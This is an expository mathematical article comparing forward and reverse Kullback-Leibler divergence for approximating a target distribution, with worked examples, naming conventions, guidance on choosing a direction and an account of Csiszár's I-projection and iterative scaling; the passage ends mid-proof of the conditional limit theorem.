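# Forward and reverse KL projection: choosing the best approximation to a target distribution within a model family

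## The two orders of the Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. One of its main uses in statistics and machine learning is to pick, from a limited set of distributions, the best approximation to a distribution that may lie outside the set. The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions can change both its value and which approximation is best.

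A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. The target, written p, is the fixed distribution that someone wants to approximate. It might be the distribution that some data come from, or the predictions of a large language model that a smaller one has to imitate. The model, written q, is the approximation, and it has to come from a model family, such as all the Gaussians (bell curves), one for each choice of mean and variance, or all the distributions that a neural network of a given design can produce as its weights vary.

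Statisticians call a model family misspecified when it does not contain the target. For example, the Gaussian family is misspecified for a target with two separate peaks, because every Gaussian has only one peak, and more data does not change this. Choosing the member of the family closest to the target then requires a definition of "closest."

For two distributions a and b over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

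KL(a‖b) = Σᵢ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ)

The divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from a, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under a to its probability under b. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For continuous quantities, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. By the usual convention for zeros, which appears in Imre Csiszár's *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975), an outcome that is impossible under a adds nothing to the sum, and an outcome that is possible under a but impossible under b makes the divergence infinite.

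Individual terms of the sum can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when a and b are equal. Adding bᵢ − aᵢ to every term shows why. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so these additions cancel and the total stays the same, while each adjusted term, aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) + bᵢ − aᵢ, is zero or positive. Amos (2026), in *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions*, recommends the adjusted sum for computing very small divergences, where large positive and negative terms in the original sum nearly cancel and rounding error can exceed the result. The adjusted sum also helps identify which outcomes a divergence comes from.

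With one distribution fixed as the target, there are two ways to fill the slots:

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Reversing the order of the divergence inverts the ratio inside the logarithm and also changes the weights. Forward KL weights each outcome by its probability under the target, while reverse KL uses its probability under the model. An outcome that is common under the target and very rare under the model therefore has a large weight in forward KL and a tiny weight in reverse KL.

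Both orders are zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so if the family contains the target, fully minimising either one gives the target. The choice of order matters only when the family excludes the target or when training stops before reaching the optimum.

### An example with three outcomes

Take the target p = (0.5, 0.49, 0.01): two outcomes that are about equally likely and a third that is rare. Suppose the family has just two members. Candidate A = (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) puts nearly everything on the first outcome, and candidate B = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) spreads its probability evenly. The contributions to each divergence, in nats, are:

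| Outcome | Forward, A | Forward, B | Reverse, A | Reverse, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.342 | 0.203 | 0.676 | −0.135 |
| 2 | 2.247 | 0.189 | −0.023 | −0.128 |
| 3 | 0.007 | −0.035 | −0.003 | 1.169 |
| Total | 1.91 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

By forward KL, B is much the closer of the two (0.36 against 1.91). By reverse KL, A is closer (0.65 against 0.91).

A's large forward KL comes from the second outcome, which is 98 times more probable under the target than under A. The logarithm of 98 is 4.58, and weighting it by the outcome's target probability of 0.49 gives 2.25. In the reverse KL, the same mismatch has a weight of only 0.005 because A almost never produces the outcome. B's large reverse KL comes from the third outcome, which is 33 times more probable under B than under the target. B produces it a third of the time, so it adds 1.17 to the reverse KL. In the forward KL,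 this mismatch has a weight of only 0.01.

Errors with small entries in the table still carry a penalty, though descriptions of the two orders often suggest otherwise. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), forward KL places zero penalty on model probability where the target has none. *TMPO* (2026), which presents a training method for diffusion models, describes an outcome that the model drops as contributing exactly zero to reverse KL, so the model can collapse onto one mode (one region of high probability) "without penalty".

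Both are right about the single term but wrong about the total. Probability placed on one outcome is unavailable to the others, and the adjusted terms show this. If A dropped the second and third outcomes and became (1, 0, 0), its reverse KL would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. The adjusted terms for the second and third outcomes would contribute 0.49 and 0.01, which are exactly their target probabilities. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) gives the same penalty for excluding an outcome under reverse KL. Likewise, under forward KL, placing probability where the target has none adds a penalty in nats equal to that probability. The asymmetry is between bounded and unbounded penalties, since the forward KL of (1, 0, 0) is infinite.

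The two orders can agree. If the target is instead (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), so that the third outcome is uncommon but not very rare, B is closer than A in both orders. The forward divergence is 0.24 for B and 1.80 for A, and the reverse divergence is 0.40 for B and 0.64 for A. Because B spreads its probability evenly, its reverse divergence is large only when an outcome is very rare under the target.

Adding the two orders together does not avoid the choice either, because the sum is a third criterion with its own built-in preference. For the original target, the sums are 2.56 for A and 1.26 for B, which favors B. Csiszár's 1975 paper notes that neither KL divergence nor its symmetric version, the sum, is a metric, and instead treats KL divergence as an analogue of squared distance.

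### Stopping short of the target

Now suppose the family contains every distribution over the three outcomes, including the target, and training starts from A. Such a model commonly assigns each outcome a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Amos gives the gradient of each divergence with respect to the logits, which a training algorithm uses to update them. The gradient is qᵢ − pᵢ for forward KL and qᵢ(sᵢ − s̄) for reverse KL, where sᵢ = log(qᵢ/pᵢ) and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ under the model, which equals the reverse KL.

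At A, the forward gradient for the neglected second outcome is −0.485 and the reverse gradient is −0.026. Both are negative, so gradient descent correctly raises the outcome's score in either case. But the reverse gradient carries the factor qᵢ, which is 0.005 here, so its first step is about eighteen times smaller at the same step size. Both runs would reach the target given enough steps, but if stopped early, the reverse run would still be close to A.

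This difference shrinks as q approaches p, because both divergences are then approximately half the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ and rank nearby candidates in almost the same way. At any distance, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that an outcome's probability under the model differs from its probability under the target by at most √(KL/2). A KL of 0.0002 nats therefore limits the error to 0.01. The same guarantee holds for forward and reverse KL, because the size of the gap between two probabilities doesn't depend on their order, although *TMPO* presents the bound as an advantage of forward KL. The choice of order determines the kind of error that remains when neither divergence can be made small.

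### Which order a name refers to

Machine learning usually calls the divergence "forward" when the target comes first and "reverse" when the model comes first. Information theory uses the names the other way round. Csiszár's 1975 paper starts from a fixed distribution R and a convex set of distributions (one that contains every weighted average of its members). The I-projection of R onto the set is the member Q that minimises KL(Q‖R), so the distribution being chosen is in the first slot. In his later lecture slides, *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*, Csiszár calls minimising over the second slot the "reverse I-projection". His example is maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a model to data, where the observed frequencies are fixed in the first slot and the fitted model goes in the second. Machine learning calls this the forward projection.

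This usage is still current. In *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (2023), a paper on measuring evidence against a hypothesis, the reverse projection also minimises over the second argument. *Minimization Problems Based on Relative α-Entropy II* (2014), on a generalisation of KL divergence, uses "forward" for minimising over the first argument and "reverse" for minimising over the second.

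Some authors also use "reverse" for whichever order their field does not normally use. Variational inference, a family of methods for approximating the distributions that arise in Bayesian statistics, normally minimises KL(q‖p), where p is the target. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, therefore call KL(p‖q) "reverse". Teh's lecture course *Probabilistic and Bayesian Machine Learning* does the same with "reversed". A reader who takes "reverse" to mean KL(q‖p) would attribute Margossian and Saul's results to the wrong order. They approximate a Gaussian whose variables are correlated by one whose variables are independent, and find that minimising KL(p‖q) recovers the variance of each variable exactly, while minimising KL(q‖p) makes the variances too small.

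Two other pairs of names are common. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) uses *M-projection* (M for moment) for target-first and *I-projection* (I for information) for model-first, taking the terms from a textbook by Kevin Murphy. In this usage, "I-projection" no longer implies that the set is convex. Minka follows Brendan Frey and colleagues in calling the target-first order *inclusive* and the model-first order *exclusive*, and uses "KL-projection" only for the target-first minimisation.

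The letters are no safer than the names. In *TMPO*, q is the target and p the model, so forward KL appears there as KL(q‖p). Software adds its own trap. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, the KL function in a widely used machine-learning library, takes the model's output as its first argument and the target as its second, which looks like the reverse order. What it computes is the target times the log ratio of target to model, and that is forward KL. To get reverse KL from it, one has to swap the roles, passing the target's log-probabilities first and the model's probabilities second. (The function's default setting also averages over all the entries of a table of probabilities where the definition calls for a sum over outcomes. The "batchmean" setting gives the correct value.)

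So it is best to ignore the label and check which distribution supplies the weights in the formula's average. If it is the distribution being held fixed, the divergence is forward KL, whatever the author calls it. The Graduate Descent blog post *KL-Divergence as an Objective Function* offers a mnemonic from Philip Resnik, "When the truth comes first, you get the whole truth."

Another set of labels describes the approximation that each order tends to return. Forward KL is called *zero-avoiding* because it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the target can produce, so any model with a finite forward KL avoids such zeros. Reverse KL is called *zero-forcing* because it is infinite if the model can produce something the target cannot, so any model with a finite reverse KL must be zero wherever the target is. Minka compares the two kinds of mistake to false negatives and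 false positives. The lecture slides of *Introduction to Machine Learning* instead use "zero-avoiding" for reverse KL, presumably because the model then avoids the places where the target is near zero.

The terms *mode-covering* (or mass-covering) and *mode-seeking* are looser than zero-avoiding and zero-forcing, which describe properties that follow directly from the formulas. When a target has several modes, the forward fit is expected to spread over all of them and the reverse fit to settle on one. Where the best fit lands also depends on the target and the family, so Amos writes that forward KL is "typically" mode-covering and reverse KL "often" mode-seeking.

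## Deciding which direction suits the target and the use

A practical way to choose between forward and reverse KL is to ask first what information about the target is available, then whether the divergence is finite for the model family, and then which errors would do the most harm. This order makes sense because the available information often makes it possible to compute only one direction.

### What information about the target is available

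Some targets come only as samples. A collection of photographs, for example, consists of draws from a distribution whose formula nobody knows. Forward KL suits this case because it splits into two averages over the target:

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p] − E_p[log q]

Here E_p means the average over outcomes drawn from p. The first average does not depend on the model, so minimising forward KL means maximising the average log-probability that the model gives to the samples. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* that the first average is usually unknown, so one can minimise forward KL without learning how large the divergence is. The training loss can show that one model fits the target better than another, but not that either is close to it.

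Other targets come as a formula with a missing constant. The main example is the posterior distribution in Bayesian statistics, which describes what to believe about an unknown quantity after seeing some data. It is proportional to a product that is often easy to compute, but the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is usually out of reach. Writing the target as p(x) = p̃(x)/Z, where Z is the unknown constant, gives

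KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q − log p̃] + log Z

Reverse KL averages over draws from the model, which are easy to get, and log Z is the same for every model. *Marginal Flow* (2025), which presents a method for learning densities, describes this as the most common reason for using reverse KL.

A simulator can sometimes supply the posterior samples needed to minimise forward KL, even when nobody can draw repeatedly from the posterior for one chosen data set. If someone draws a parameter at random from its prior and runs the simulator with it to produce artificial data, the parameter is a draw from the posterior for those data. Dax and colleagues describe how to train a network on many such pairs of parameters and data, which minimises forward KL averaged over the possible data sets.

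When both samples from the target and its density are available, either direction can be used. Dax and colleagues usually prefer forward KL in this case because its optimisation is more stable. Training by reverse KL uses only outcomes that the model already produces, which makes it hard to discover parts of the target that the model misses. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (2021), however, found that reverse KL gave more accurate and reliable fits on heavy-tailed posteriors, even though the forward runs used 20 times as many random draws to estimate each gradient. The two findings are compatible because the stability of forward KL depends on having real draws from the target, and those posteriors had no ready supply of them.

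Some projects use both directions. *Flow-Based Surrogates for High-Dimensional Likelihoods in Experimental Neutrino Physics* (2026), for example, minimises the average of the forward and reverse KL divergences. Sampling from the target took a lot of computation, and sampling from the model can make training very unstable early on, so the method samples from a third distribution and reweights those samples.

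Finally, there may be no target distribution, only constraints, such as that a die's average roll is 4.5. Many distributions satisfy that constraint, and we can choose among them with Csiszár's I-projection, perhaps using a fair die as the fixed distribution R.

### Whether the divergence is finite

A divergence that is infinite for every member of the family cannot be used to rank them. The simplest cause is that the target and the models allow different outcomes.

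If the target is an exponential distribution of waiting times with a mean of 1, negative values are impossible. Every Gaussian gives them some probability, so the reverse KL of every Gaussian is infinite. Forward KL is finite, and it is 0.42 nats for the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the target. With a Gaussian target and exponential models, forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is finite. Both are infinite when the target and the model each give probability to values that the other rules out, as with a uniform target on 0 to 1 and a uniform model on 0.5 to 1.5.

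Matching ranges are not enough, because the tails also matter. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped and positive everywhere, like a Gaussian, but its density 1/(π(1 + x²)) falls off only as 1/x². For a Cauchy target p and a Gaussian model q with mean m and variance v, writing out the Gaussian's log density gives

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p] + ½ log(2πv) + E_p[(x − m)²]/(2v)

The first term is −log(4π), which is finite. The last term contains the target's second moment, the average squared distance from m. For large x, x² times the Cauchy density approaches 1/π, so the integral grows without bound as its range widens. The forward KL is therefore infinite for every m and v.

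In the reverse direction, the average runs over the Gaussian:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q] + log π + E_q[log(1 + x²)]

The reverse KL is finite because log(1 + x²) never exceeds x² and a Gaussian has a finite second moment. For the standard Gaussian, it is 0.26 nats. *Testing the Isotropic Cauchy Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same contrast for many dimensions. If the Gaussian is instead the target and the Cauchy is the model, the forward KL is 0.26 nats and the reverse KL is infinite.

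The argument also applies to other pairs of distributions. *Free energy Estimation on Any State Space* (2026) shows that the divergence is infinite whenever its first distribution has an infinite second moment and the second is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

The problem is easy to miss because an average over a finite sample is always finite. A Gaussian fitted to Cauchy data looks ordinary, but its variance tends to keep growing as more data arrive.

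An approximation can have a finite reverse KL and still have the wrong tails. In *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022), light-tailed models fitted to a Cauchy target looked reasonable in the middle of the distribution but were exponentially wrong in the tails. Their samples failed a standard goodness-of-fit test much more often than samples from a family that allowed heavy tails. For such targets, changing the family usually helps more than changing the direction of the KL.

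### Which errors are costly

If both directions are computable and finite, the choice depends on which mistakes matter. To quantify these mistakes, we can use the fact that merging outcomes into groups never raises the KL divergence. The divergence over the original outcomes equals the divergence over the groups plus the average divergence inside the groups, and this average cannot be negative. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) describe that inequality in *Fano's inequality for random variables* as meaning that transforming data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart.

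Suppose the reverse KL is ε, and let S be the set of outcomes that the model can produce. If we group the outcomes into S and the rest, the model gives S a probability of 1, so the divergence between the grouped distributions is log(1/p(S)), where p(S) is the target's probability of S. This is at most ε, so p(S) is at least exp(−ε), and the model can omit at most 1 − exp(−ε) of the target's probability. That is 9.5% at ε = 0.1 and half at ε = ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that copies the target on S and rescales it reaches this bound, so a model with a reverse KL of 0.69 nats can entirely miss one of two equally large modes.

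By the same argument with p and q exchanged, a model with a forward KL of ε can put at most 1 − exp(−ε) of its probability where the target has none. The Gaussian model of waiting times has a forward KL of 0.42 nats, so it can put at most 34% of its probability on negative times. It actually puts 16% there.

These limits use the total divergence. For a sequence, this is the sum of the average KLs at each step, so 0.1 nats per word is 10 nats over a 100-word text. A model with a reverse KL of 10 nats could omit 99.995% of the target's probability over whole texts, so the bound is almost useless.

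Many costly outcomes are rare under the target without being impossible. Let A be such an event, and merge the outcomes into A and everything else. With a reverse KL of ε,

ε ≥ q(A) ln(q(A)/p(A)) + (1 − q(A)) ln((1 − q(A))/(1 − p(A)))

The terms that involve only q(A) add up to at least −ln 2, and the term with 1 − p(A) is never negative. What remains is ε ≥ q(A) ln(1/p(A)) − ln 2, or

q(A) ≤ (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/p(A))

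Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove a more general version. If the target gives A a probability of one in a million and ε is 0.1, the model can give it at most 5.7%, while Pinsker's inequality only guarantees a bound of about 22%. (*Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026) has a slightly sharper formula, with 1 + 1/p(A) inside the logarithm, but the difference is negligible for an event this rare.) For forward KL, exchanging p and q gives p(A) ≤ (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/q(A)), which limits how probable an event can be under the target when its probability under the model is close to zero.

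The simple formula is still loose. Solving the two-group inequality numerically gives the true maximum, and doing this for each direction shows how they differ at 0.1 nats:

| Direction held to 0.1 nats | Largest model probability for an event that is one in a million under the target | Largest target probability for an event that is one in a million under the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 1.2% | 9.5% |
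| Forward KL | 9.5% | 1.2% |

As the event becomes rarer, the 1.2% entries shrink slowly towards zero, while the 9.5% entries barely change. Even 1.2% is about 12,000 times the correct rate, so a small KL in either direction is poor protection against a rare disaster.

Reverse KL is therefore the better choice when a bad output does more harm than a missing one. The University of Edinburgh lecture notes *Variational objectives and KL Divergence* give the example of a forward fit centred on parameter values that are implausible given the data, which makes it a poor basis for predictions. However, reverse KL tends to produce a model that is too narrow, as *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2021) also notes. This is a serious fault if the purpose is to report uncertainty.

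Leaving out parts of the target is the more serious error when variety matters, as in image generation. *TMPO* reports an average 9.1% gain in image diversity over earlier methods, using an objective that its proof connects to forward KL. This is weak evidence for forward KL, because the training loss averages log-ratios over samples from the model, as reverse KL does.

### What the two objectives measure

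In data compression, forward KL is the average extra code length per outcome when outcomes come from p but the code is ideal for a model q instead. An ideal code for q gives an outcome x a length of log(1/q(x)), so outcomes that are likely under q get short codes. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the target's own code averages 1.07 bits per outcome (a bit is 0.69 nats). The code for the even-handed candidate B averages 1.58 bits, and the code for the concentrated candidate A averages 3.83.

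Forward KL also measures forecast quality under the log score, which gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the outcome. It is the average score lost by forecasting q instead of the true distribution p. So for someone who will use the model to compress data or issue forecasts under this score, forward KL is the actual loss.

Reverse KL can be rearranged into

KL(q‖p) = −(E_q[log p] + H(q))

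where H(q) = −E_q[log q] is the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Reverse KL therefore ranks models by the average log density of their outputs under the target plus their own entropy. Candidate B has 1.04 nats more entropy than A, but its outputs score 1.29 nats worse on average under the target, so A wins by 0.26 nats (the small mismatch is rounding). Without the entropy term, the best model would put all its probability on the target's single most probable outcome.

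In physics, reverse KL is the amount by which the free energy of a distribution q exceeds the free energy at equilibrium. If each state x has energy E(x) and the temperature is 1, the equilibrium distribution is p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. The free energy of q is its average energy minus its entropy, and its lowest possible value is −log Z, reached when q = p. The University of Edinburgh notes use the name "variational free energy" for the computable part, q's free energy, whose negative is the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

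### When the real loss is something else

Forward KL is close to the right loss for importance sampling, which estimates averages under the target by drawing from the model and weighting each draw by p/q. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that, under fairly general conditions, roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) draws are both necessary and sufficient, or about 22,000 draws when the KL is 10 nats. Forward KL can still mislead when the goal is to estimate the probability of a rare event, because p in that formula must then be the original target conditioned on the event. A model that fits the original target well overall may be of little help.

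The formula also doesn't guarantee a finite mean squared error. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives an example with finite KL but infinite mean squared error, because the error depends on squared weights and KL only on their logarithms. This can happen even with two Gaussians. By the tail formula in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence* (2018), the weights have infinite variance when the target's variance is at least twice the model's. At exactly twice, with equal means, the forward KL is only 0.15 nats and the reverse KL is 0.10. Someone who needs a bound on the squared error should check the average squared weight instead.

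Neither direction accounts for how much each outcome matters. An insurer's model that drops the largest 0.1% of claims and rescales the remaining probabilities has a reverse KL of 0.001 nats, although those claims may make up much of the total payout. Forward KL would be infinite for that model, but it has a similar weakness with claims that are too large. Mixing in 0.1% of unrealistically large claims adds at most 0.001 nats to the forward KL and can raise the model's average claim by any amount.

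KL divergence also ignores how far apart outcomes are, since relabelling them leaves it unchanged. If a model wrongly puts some of the probability for 20 degrees on 21, the penalty is the same as if it had put it on 40, provided the target gives 21 and 40 the same probability. Where these distances matter, a better way to compare models is by the losses from the decisions they lead to, or by a measure such as the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

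## Projecting onto a set of constraints: Csiszár's I-projection

Csiszár (1975) studied the I-projection of a fixed distribution R onto a convex set of distributions, which is the distribution Q in the set that minimises KL(Q‖R). In the example of a die whose rolls average 4.5, the set contains every distribution over the six faces with that average, and R is the fair die's distribution.

The I-projection is a reverse projection with R as the target, but the information comes from the constraints, and R is a default that determines whatever they leave open. In most approximation problems, the information comes from the target, and the model family is restricted for convenience. When R gives all outcomes the same probability, KL(Q‖R) equals the entropy of R minus the entropy of Q, so the I-projection is the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraints, also called the maximum-entropy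 distribution.

### Existence and uniqueness

Csiszár proves that the I-projection exists if the set is closed in variation distance and has at least one member with finite divergence from R. The variation distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

The proof uses an identity for any two members P₁ and P₂ and their midpoint M, the equal-weight average of the two:

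KL(P₁‖R) + KL(P₂‖R) = 2 KL(M‖R) + KL(P₁‖M) + KL(P₂‖M)

Because the set is convex, it contains M, so KL(M‖R) is at least d, the greatest lower bound on the divergences in the set. Take a sequence of members whose divergences approach d. For two members late in the sequence, the left side is only slightly above 2d, so the last two terms on the right must be close to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, both members are then close to M and therefore to each other, so the sequence converges. Its limit is in the set because the set is closed, and a continuity argument shows that the limit's divergence is d.

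The identity also shows that the I-projection is unique. If two different members both had divergence d, the last two terms would be positive, so M would have a divergence below d, which is impossible because d is the minimum. This argument uses the strict convexity of KL(Q‖R) in Q.

A set that isn't closed may have no closest member. If the constraint is that the die's average must be strictly greater than 4.5, any candidate can be improved by bringing its average a little closer to 4.5. Heavy tails can cause the same problem less obviously. Suppose R is a distribution over the positive integers with probabilities proportional to 1/x⁴. Its mean is 1.11, and the constraint is that the mean must be 2. Moving a tiny probability ε onto a huge number N can raise the mean to 2 while adding at most about ε log(1/R(N)) nats of divergence. This divergence shrinks to zero as ε shrinks and N grows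 in proportion to 1/ε. Members of the set can therefore get arbitrarily close to R, but none is closest, because only R itself has zero divergence and its mean isn't 2. This can't happen with a die, because fixing the average of a bounded quantity always gives a closed set.

### The Pythagorean inequality

If Q is the I-projection of R onto a convex set, every member P of the set satisfies

KL(P‖R) ≥ KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖R)

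To see why, take a small step from Q towards P, to the mixture (1 − λ)Q + λP. The mixture is still in the set, so its divergence from R is at least that of Q, and the slope of the divergence at λ = 0 cannot be negative. Differentiating shows that this slope is

Σₓ (P(x) − Q(x)) log(Q(x)/R(x)) = KL(P‖R) − KL(P‖Q) − KL(Q‖R)

and the inequality follows. The converse is immediate: a member Q that satisfies the inequality for every P must be the projection, because KL(P‖Q) is never negative.

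The same thing happens in ordinary geometry. If Q is the point of a convex region nearest to an outside point R, the angle at Q between the directions to R and to any other point P of the region is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from P to R is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from P to Q and from Q to R. If the region is a flat plane, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes Pythagoras' theorem. KL divergence takes the place of squared distance, although Csiszár warns that the analogy has limits. For example, distributions on the straight line between R and Q need not have Q as their projection.

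The inequality gives a practical reason to use Q. Suppose the true distribution P is unknown but satisfies the constraints. Then forecasting with Q instead of R improves the average log score by KL(P‖R) − KL(P‖Q), which is at least KL(Q‖R) for every such P.

The slope argument also shows that Q gives positive probability to every outcome allowed by some member at finite divergence from R. If Q gave such an outcome zero probability, the slope towards that member would be minus infinity, and a small step towards it would lower the divergence, which Q already minimises. Reverse KL's reputed tendency to drop whole regions of its target therefore depends on the shape of the model family as well as on the direction of the divergence.

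### Linear constraints and exponential tilting

Suppose the constraints fix the averages of some functions f₁, …, fₖ, so the set contains every P with Σₓ P(x)fᵢ(x) = aᵢ. Such a set is called linear. The I-projection then has the form

Q(x) = c R(x) exp(t₁f₁(x) + … + tₖfₖ(x))

where the numbers tᵢ make the averages come out right and c makes the probabilities add up to one. This reweighting of R is called exponential tilting. (Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tilts a language model in the same way, with a reward in place of the functions fᵢ.)

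A tilted distribution that satisfies the constraints must be the projection. The logarithm of Q(x)/R(x) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the fᵢ, and these have the same averages under every member of the set. The slope from Q towards any P is therefore zero, which turns the inequality into an equality, the Pythagorean identity:

KL(P‖R) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖R)

Csiszár shows that when the constraints fix finitely many averages, the projection, if it exists, always has the tilted form, except on outcomes that the constraints rule out. For instance, if the die has to average exactly 6, the only distribution in the set puts all its probability on six, which no finite t can produce. With infinitely many constraints, the identity can fail. The 1975 paper constructs an infinite list of constraints on distributions over the interval from 0 to 1 for which the inequality is strict for some members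 of the set.

### The die

The die has one constraint function, the number on the face. Tilting multiplies the probability of face k by exp(tk), so each face is exp(t) times as probable as the one before it. A convenient way to find t, given in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022), is to maximise 4.5t − log E_R[exp(t × face)]. The maximum value is the divergence of the projection from R. The maximum is at t = 0.371, so each face is 1.449 times as probable as the previous one.

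| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| I-projection | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The divergence of the projection from the fair die is 0.178 nats. To check the Pythagorean identity, take a die that lands on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half, which also averages 4.5. Its divergence is log 3, or 1.099 nats, from the fair die and 0.920 nats from the projection, and the difference is 0.178 up to rounding. Every other die with an average of 4.5 gives the same difference. Someone who forecasts with the projection instead of the fair die therefore gains an average of 0.178 nats of log score per roll, whichever of these dice is rolled.

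If the average must be *at least* 4.5, the projection stays the same, but the identity becomes an inequality for dice with a higher average. A die that always lands on 6 has a divergence of 1.792 nats from the fair die, while the two terms on the right add up to 1.235. By a lemma of Yu's, the gap of 0.557 is t times the amount by which the average exceeds 4.5.

### Iterative scaling

Finding the projection is harder when there are many constraints, but satisfying them one group at a time may still be easy. Csiszár's *Information Theoretic Methods in Probability and Statistics* traces the standard method to R. Kruithof, who used it in 1937 to estimate telephone traffic. Each exchange counts its outgoing and incoming calls, but nobody counts the calls between particular pairs of exchanges. A complete table of these calls is available from an earlier day.

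Suppose there are two exchanges, A and B, and the earlier day had 100 calls. Today, 70 calls left A and 30 left B, while 60 arrived at A and 40 at B. The method multiplies each row of the old table by the factor that makes its outgoing total match today's. This makes the incoming totals wrong, so the method then rescales the columns to correct them. That makes the row totals slightly wrong again, so it repeats both steps.

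| Stage | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier day | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Match outgoing calls | 56 | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| Match incoming calls | 49.4 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 22.5 |
| Match outgoing calls again | 51.7 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 20.4 |
| Match incoming calls again | 50.6 | 18.9 | 9.4 | 21.1 |
| Limit | 50.8 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 20.8 |

Scaling rows and columns preserves the old table's pattern of who calls whom, as measured by the ratio (A to A × B to B)/(A to B × B to A), which is 6 at every stage.

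C. T. Ireland and Kullback recognised in 1968 that each step is an I-projection, once the counts are divided by 100 to make them probabilities. This follows from the grouping rule for KL divergence, with the rows as the groups. The required row totals fix the divergence between the groups, and scaling each row by a single factor makes the divergence within them zero, so no other table with those totals is closer to the table before the step.

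Csiszár filled a gap in their proof that the procedure converges. Let P be any table that meets all the constraints, and Pₙ the table after n steps. Each step projects onto a linear set, so the Pythagorean identity applies, and KL(P‖Pₙ) falls at each step by exactly KL(Pₙ‖Pₙ₋₁). These reductions cannot add up to more than the starting divergence KL(P‖R), so they shrink to zero, and the limit turns out to be the I-projection of R onto the tables that meet every constraint. In the telephone example, the first four reductions are 0.0823, 0.0142, 0.0022 and 0.0004 nats, which account for nearly all of the limit's divergence of 0.0990 nats from the old table.

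The proof requires a finite table. It also requires at least one solution that is zero wherever R is zero, because scaling cannot make a zero entry positive. Csiszár notes that convergence proofs for continuous densities need additional assumptions.

Scaling a row works because its total is a sum over a group of outcomes. A constraint such as an average of 4.5 does not divide the outcomes into groups. In 1972, J. N. Darroch and D. Ratcliff introduced generalised iterative scaling for such cases. This method adjusts for all the constraints in each step. The tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics* proves that it also converges to the I-projection, by showing that it is ordinary alternating I-projection on a larger set of outcomes.

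### Why conditioning leads to the same distribution

So far, minimising KL(Q‖R) has been one possible rule for choosing a distribution. The conditional limit theorem shows that ordinary probability theory can lead to the same choice. Suppose someone rolls a fair die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5. Given this report, the distribution of the first roll is approximately the Q that minimises KL(Q‖R) among distributions with mean 4.5, where R is the uniform distribution on the six faces.

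For small numbers of rolls, we can count the equally likely sequences that have the right total:

| First roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 rolls, total 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 rolls, total 18 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 rolls, total 45 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| I-projection | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

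Suppose we draw n independent outcomes from R and condition on their observed frequencies lying in a suitable convex set. As n grows, the conditional distribution of one outcome converges to Q, the I-projection of R onto the set. Csiszár proved this in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984). Any fixed number of the outcomes also behave almost like independent draws from Q. All n together do not, since if the condition fixes their average, the first n − 1 outcomes determine the last. Earlier results covered a finite number of constraints on sample averages. The 1984 theorem allows more general sets, including some that have no closest member to R, and proves convergence in KL divergence, which is stronger than convergence in variation distance.

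The proof in Csiszár's later survey is short. Let J be the joint distribution of all n outcomes given the condition, and write Rⁿ and Qⁿ for n independent draws from R and Q. Conditioning divides the probability of every permitted sequence by the probability of the condition, so

KL(J‖Rⁿ) = −log Pr(condition)

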